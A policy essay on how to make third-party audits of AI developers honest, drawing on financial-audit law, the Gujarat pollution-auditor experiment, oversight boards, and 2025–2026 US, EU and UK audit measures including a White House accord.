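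Keeping reports anonymous would be the hardest part. Many thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but a report about the largest training run at a leading AI developer might point to one company and a handful of people. The host could delay reports and combine similar ones, but the published versions often wouldn't be specific enough for an auditor to verify. They would still help auditors decide what to ask. For example, if engineers at several companies had admitted to accidentally training a model on its own chain of thought, every auditor would know to ask about it.

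### Lying to a financial auditor

US securities law takes the opposite approach and penalizes people who mislead auditors. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 13b2-2 prohibits a public company's directors and officers from making materially false statements to its auditor or leaving out material facts the auditor needs. Since 2003 it has also prohibited them, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating or misleading the auditor if they knew or should have known that this could make the accounts materially misleading. The ban on omissions is especially relevant to AI audits because a missing document is hard to detect from outside.

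The record is mixed. An earlier version of the rule covered officers when HealthSouth, a US healthcare company, inflated its profits by billions of dollars in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Its accounting staff knew that the auditors questioned additions to fixed assets only above a certain size, so they kept the false entries smaller. Several executives later pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud.

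Proving that someone misled an auditor can also be difficult. In 2010 a federal appeals court overturned the convictions of a former finance chief of the software company Network Associates, including those for lying to auditors, because the evidence was insufficient. Such cases show that people break the rule and that some escape punishment, but not how many others told the truth because of the rule.

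For such a rule to work, an AI company would have to make a formal statement for the auditor to test, as it does with its accounts. Someone would also have to define what counts as a material error in a claim like "the risk is very low", and a public agency would need the power to investigate. SB 53 already bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it has no rule for the individual managers who answer an auditor's questions.

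If every engineer faced the threat of punishment, they would probably refer the auditor's questions to a lawyer. It seems better to threaten only executives and give everyone else terms closer to those in aviation. An engineer who accidentally trained a model on its own chain of thought should be able to admit it without being punished, but an executive who knows about it and denies it to the auditor should face a penalty.

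## Who should license, choose and pay the auditors?

Penalties for misleading an auditor do little good if the auditor would rather not find problems. When a developer picks and pays its own auditor, an auditor that writes a harsh report can lose that client and scare off others. Even an honest auditor may therefore agree to a narrower scope or give the client the benefit of the doubt on a close call.

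Whether leniency pays depends on four quantities. Let V be the value of the client's future business, and q the amount by which a lenient report raises the chance of keeping it. Let L be what the auditor would lose if someone exposed the leniency, and p the chance that someone does. A purely self-interested auditor will be lenient if

q × V > p × L

Suppose a client's business is worth $1 million to an auditor, a lenient report raises the chance of keeping it by 30 percentage points, and being exposed would cost the auditor $5 million. The auditor then profits from leniency if the chance of exposure is below 6%. When most of the evidence is confidential, the chance could easily be that low.

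Auditors in other industries seem to respond to these incentives. Raji and colleagues cite studies showing that car owners who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones, and that emissions-testing garages pass more dirty cars when they can sell the owner other services. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

Working for free removes only part of an auditor's conflict of interest, because unpaid evaluators such as METR and Transluce still need developers to invite them back. Who chooses the auditor therefore matters even when the auditor is unpaid.

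### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. The system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors and renewed their certificates every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

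The audit system still worked badly. Plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), and those that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that the researchers found to be subject to the audits. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the ordinary system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

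1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
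4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also had the colleges check some plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter from boilers, the auditors had reported 7% of readings over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had also reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% for the colleges.

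The results for all pollutants together, calculated from the paper's estimates, were roughly these:

| Readings within the legal limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reforms therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. So the improvement came at least partly from the change in incentives, not just from honest firms joining the new system.

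Pollution also fell at the plants in the reformed system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network the researchers belong to, reports this as a 28% fall. The finding on pollution is less solid than the one about false reports. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The finding also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the fall by almost half.

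Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to act on large violations, so accurate reports gave the worst polluters more reason to clean up. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over.

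Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each reform contributed, because they introduced the first three together. The fourth, the bonus, came later, and the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply just as it started, which suggests that it helped. They think the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor can simply pocket the higher pay, and without random assignment, even an auditor who is checked gains from a reputation for leniency. In the formula above, random assignment lowers q, back-checks raise p, and better pay raises L.

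They tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but warn that two years may be too short to judge, since the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

### What India kept

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, found that the on-site back-checks still hadn't started four years later. A former official said the regulator had first taken up only the "practicable" suggestions. No official gave 3ie a specific reason for leaving out the back-checks, but 3ie suspects a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

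Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but made no changes. In 2025, India introduced national audit rules, with an agency to certify, register and monitor auditors. According to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), regulators can hire these auditors, but industries can also hire them to check their own compliance. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* notes that the rules mention that auditors may be allocated randomly, and argues that the rules also need pooled payment and penalties for false reports.

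Governments seem to find licensing the easiest reform to accept. Gujarat had licensed its auditors since 1996, but they still reported far too many plants as compliant.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment applies best to bias audits of hiring software, because these audits use a fixed formula, many companies need them, and a second auditor can repeat the calculation from the same records. A city could collect a set fee from each employer or vendor, assign auditors at random from a list, and have someone else redo a fifth of the audits.

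Random assignment is harder to apply to safety audits of the most capable models. It works when auditors are numerous and interchangeable, but only a few organisations can currently assess a leading developer, and each needs weeks or months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields, where getting to know a client is expensive, an auditor should keep each assignment for longer than a year.

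Back-checks also lose much of their force when each auditor does only a few large jobs. If each false reading has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies ten has a chance of escaping of

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If a regulator checks a fifth of safety audits in full, an AI auditor who writes one misleading report a year would take ten years to run the same risk of being caught as an auditor who writes ten in one year. The regulator could make up for this by checking part of every audit instead.

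The checkers in Gujarat also had something definite to measure. If an auditor recorded 140 milligrams and the college found 300, the discrepancy counted against the auditor. A second auditor can check a model's test scores in the same way by re-running the tests, but if the first auditor agreed that a risk was "very low" and the second thinks it is "low", either could be right. A bonus for accuracy would not suit overall judgements about risk, because nobody knows the correct answer at the time. It might also push auditors to agree with each other.

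Auditors in Gujarat also scheduled their visits in advance, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that plants could have run their pollution-control equipment just for the visit. AI developers have more ways to change their behavior for an audit, and assigning auditors at random doesn't prevent any of them.

Paying auditors from a central pool is probably the easiest part to copy. A pool covering six companies would need only $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year, at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic audit. Deciding who controls the pool is harder.

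### An overseer for the auditors

A dedicated body could supervise AI auditors, as one does for financial auditors in the United States. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, investigators found that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the auditors of listed companies, sets their standards, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them.

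Raji and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. The board would set the scope and standards of audits and could discipline auditors who break the rules. It could also require companies to change auditors periodically and forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit. Raji and colleagues also prefer that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. This goes further than the PCAOB's system, in which listed companies still choose and pay their auditors.

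There is some evidence that inspecting auditors helps. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which financial auditors whom the US regulator, the PCAOB, could inspect did better work than those it couldn't, who were mostly abroad. They are less sure about requiring companies to change auditors regularly, because an auditor who knows a company well may be too friendly with it but also understands it better.

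The body that oversees auditors can itself be captured by them. In the 2010s the accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB, the US board that inspects auditors, and obtained confidential lists of which KPMG audits the board was about to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, and several of those involved faced criminal charges. The risk is probably greater in AI, because evaluators, developers and government institutes recruit from the same small group of people. An AI audit board could reduce it by barring its staff from joining an auditor or developer for a year or two after they leave, although this would make recruiting harder. The KPMG case also shows an advantage of having a board, because the leak was a clear offence that authorities could investigate and punish.

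Manheim and colleagues' audit standards board would have the narrower job of keeping the methods and criteria for AI audits up to date. A standing committee might be too slow for a field in which models change every few months, but the usual alternative, a fixed standard that nobody is responsible for updating, is slower still. A more serious concern is that developers would dominate the board because they employ most of the experts, so it would need its own budget and technical staff to resist their influence.

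### A board that investigates failures

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in an opinion article for the journal *PNAS*. He modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents in the United States. He wanted independent oversight at three stages: a review of plans before a system is built, continuous monitoring while people use it, and an investigation after something goes wrong.

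The NTSB publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. This helps it stay independent, because it has no earlier decisions of its own to defend. It already investigates some accidents that involve AI, such as self-driving car crashes.

Investigations come too late for the people an accident harmed, and some AI risks might be too severe to learn from afterwards, so investigations shouldn't be the only safeguard. But serious accidents usually follow smaller ones, and a public board with the power to demand records could have investigated incidents like the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. METR could examine only the questions it had agreed with OpenAI. The board could have set its own, including whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

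### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", most recently in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable rate of accidents, and license private companies to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these private regulators, which would write the detailed rules and check that its clients follow them. Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators can pay for scarce experts and will compete to find better and cheaper methods.

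Private regulators would also compete for clients, who may prefer lenient regulators, as car owners prefer lenient inspectors. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government measure the results and revoke the licences of regulators whose clients do badly. This could work for frequent, visible harms. If a licensed regulator oversees hiring tools, the state can check the tools' impact ratios every year. It works much less well for catastrophes, because a careless regulator's clients could easily go a decade without one, and revoking the licence afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm.

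California's SB 813 started as a version of this idea. An early draft would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if a licensed private body had certified their model. The defence gave developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but it might also have made it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win compensation, even if the certifier had been lenient.

The version that legislators passed in 2026 is more modest, judging by the summary in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. It asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to study licensing and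 recommend legislation. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped inform lawmakers in all three states discussed in the article, expects a Virginia licensing bill in early 2027.

A register lets customers see who the auditors are and lets the state strike them off. Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in many industries and found some form of accreditation in every one where the auditee selects and pays the auditor, so AI has been unusual in lacking it. But Gujarat's experience suggests that a register alone won't make auditors report honestly. The ban on unregistered audits could also do harm if the state defines an audit broadly, because it might then cover academics and journalists who test products without the company's permission.

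### Testing by government institutes

Governments can also test models themselves, as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do. These institutes don't depend on fees, and their staff can handle secrets about weapons or cyberattacks that a private auditor might not be allowed to see.

Auditors depend on developers for access unless a law requires developers to grant it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts proposed 90 days.

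The results may also stay secret. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework for these federal reviews, which was then confidential. If outsiders don't know what the government tests for, they can't tell whether a reviewed model passed anything. Details of tests for weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon, which is a reason to withhold particular questions and results but not the rules of the process.

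Government testers can also miss things that outsiders notice. Raji and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST tested face recognition software for years before it began measuring differences between demographic groups, which it did only after the *Gender Shades* audit. Its later tests found that the software could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Government testing is therefore useful alongside independent audits, but it would be risky to rely on it instead.

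### The proposals compared

The table below compares four of these arrangements. Where a proposal leaves a point open, the entry follows the institution that the proposal is modelled on. The table omits an audit standards board because such a board would mainly do the first job.

| | Oversight board | Algorithms safety board | Licensed verifiers | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the criteria | The board | The board, case by case | Government sets goals, verifiers write rules | The institute |
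| Accredits auditors | The board or an accreditation body | Uses its own investigators | Government | Uses its own staff |
| Assigns auditors | Ideally a regulator or accreditation body | The board picks its cases | The developer chooses | Government, usually with the developer's consent |
| Pays | Ideally a central fund | Taxpayers | The developer | Taxpayers |
| Sees the full report | The board, when it inspects an audit | The board | The verifier, and government if it asks | Government and the developer |
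| Can punish | The board can punish auditors | Nobody; it makes recommendations | Government can revoke licences | Nobody, unless a law allows it |

For the most capable models, the best design would probably combine several approaches. Developers would pay a levy into a fund, and an oversight board would use it to hire each developer's auditor for a term of perhaps three years. A developer could object to its auditor only over a specific conflict of interest. A government institute would repeat some of the auditor's tests, and a separate board would investigate serious incidents, including any the auditor should have foreseen.

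This would be slow to set up, and almost all of the penalties in the table fall on auditors rather than on the companies they audit, a weakness that none of the proposals fully solves. In Gujarat, plants polluted less because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An honest auditor can tell a government that a model is dangerous, but the government also needs the power to act on that report.

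### State laws at the end of 2026

California's SB 53 is binding but doesn't require an independent audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting developers to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that says how far they used outside evaluators, though they could lawfully report using none. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this before passing the bill. According to Ziosi, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

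Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. According to Transparency Coalition, the act requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on auditors' access, how long developers keep the results and what they publish. Developers therefore can't choose whether to be audited, a choice that did so much damage in New York City. But if they can still pick their own auditors, Illinois will have much the same audit market that Gujarat had before 2009.

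Congress hasn't passed anything comparable. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft from June 2026, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers, but the draft has no legal force.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. It doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to test these models internally and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too.

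The code lets developers skip the external evaluation if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the underlying duties apply to every such developer. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets them. Signatories choose their own evaluators, and they send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each model, including any available reports from external evaluators. They have to publish only summaries, and only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The regulator therefore sees much more than the public does, as with the platform audits under the Digital Services Act.

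The UK has no law that requires audits of AI models. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, aims to build a profession first. It plans a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need, guidance on what information they should be able to see, and an £11 million innovation fund. The government preferred to work towards certifying individual professionals rather than accredit firms straight away, because it thought the standards weren't mature enough. It may well be right about the standards. But certification would cover auditors' skills, and a lack of skill doesn't seem to have been the problem in Gujarat, where the auditors had the required degrees in engineering and chemistry.

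### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of control that each company agreed to:

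1. internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord is, by its own description, "morally binding", so nobody can sue or fine a company for breaking it. Basu (2026) summarised part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

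In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that in early December each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish.

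| Measure | Binding? | Requires an external audit? | Requires publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | Safety framework and model reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes, every year | Yes, under rules for audit results |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes, for the state agency and auditors | No | A register of auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Only on the commission that studies licensing | No | No |
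| EU code of practice | No, but it is one way to meet binding duties | Yes, with exceptions | Summaries, if necessary |
| UK roadmap | No | No | No |
| White House accord | No | Yes | Not in the clause on auditors |

The accord lets each company decide almost everything about its auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms like itself, but the objection is correct, because the wording would let a company hire the consultants who designed its controls to assess them, as long as it called them independent.

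The third layer also covers less than it seems to, because an auditor who checks whether controls work "as intended" doesn't have to judge whether they are adequate. If a company decides to monitor 1% of its internal AI agents and does so reliably, the control is working as intended. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have the same limitation.

OpenAI and Anthropic could probably meet the December deadline with evaluators they already host, since the accord allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. That might be better than six new contracts with consulting firms, because METR and Transluce already disclose their terms. The companies could also go beyond the accord at little cost by paying into a common fund and letting someone else match auditors to companies. Six developers are enough to start, and unlike the plants in Gujarat, they wouldn't need a court's permission to change the system.
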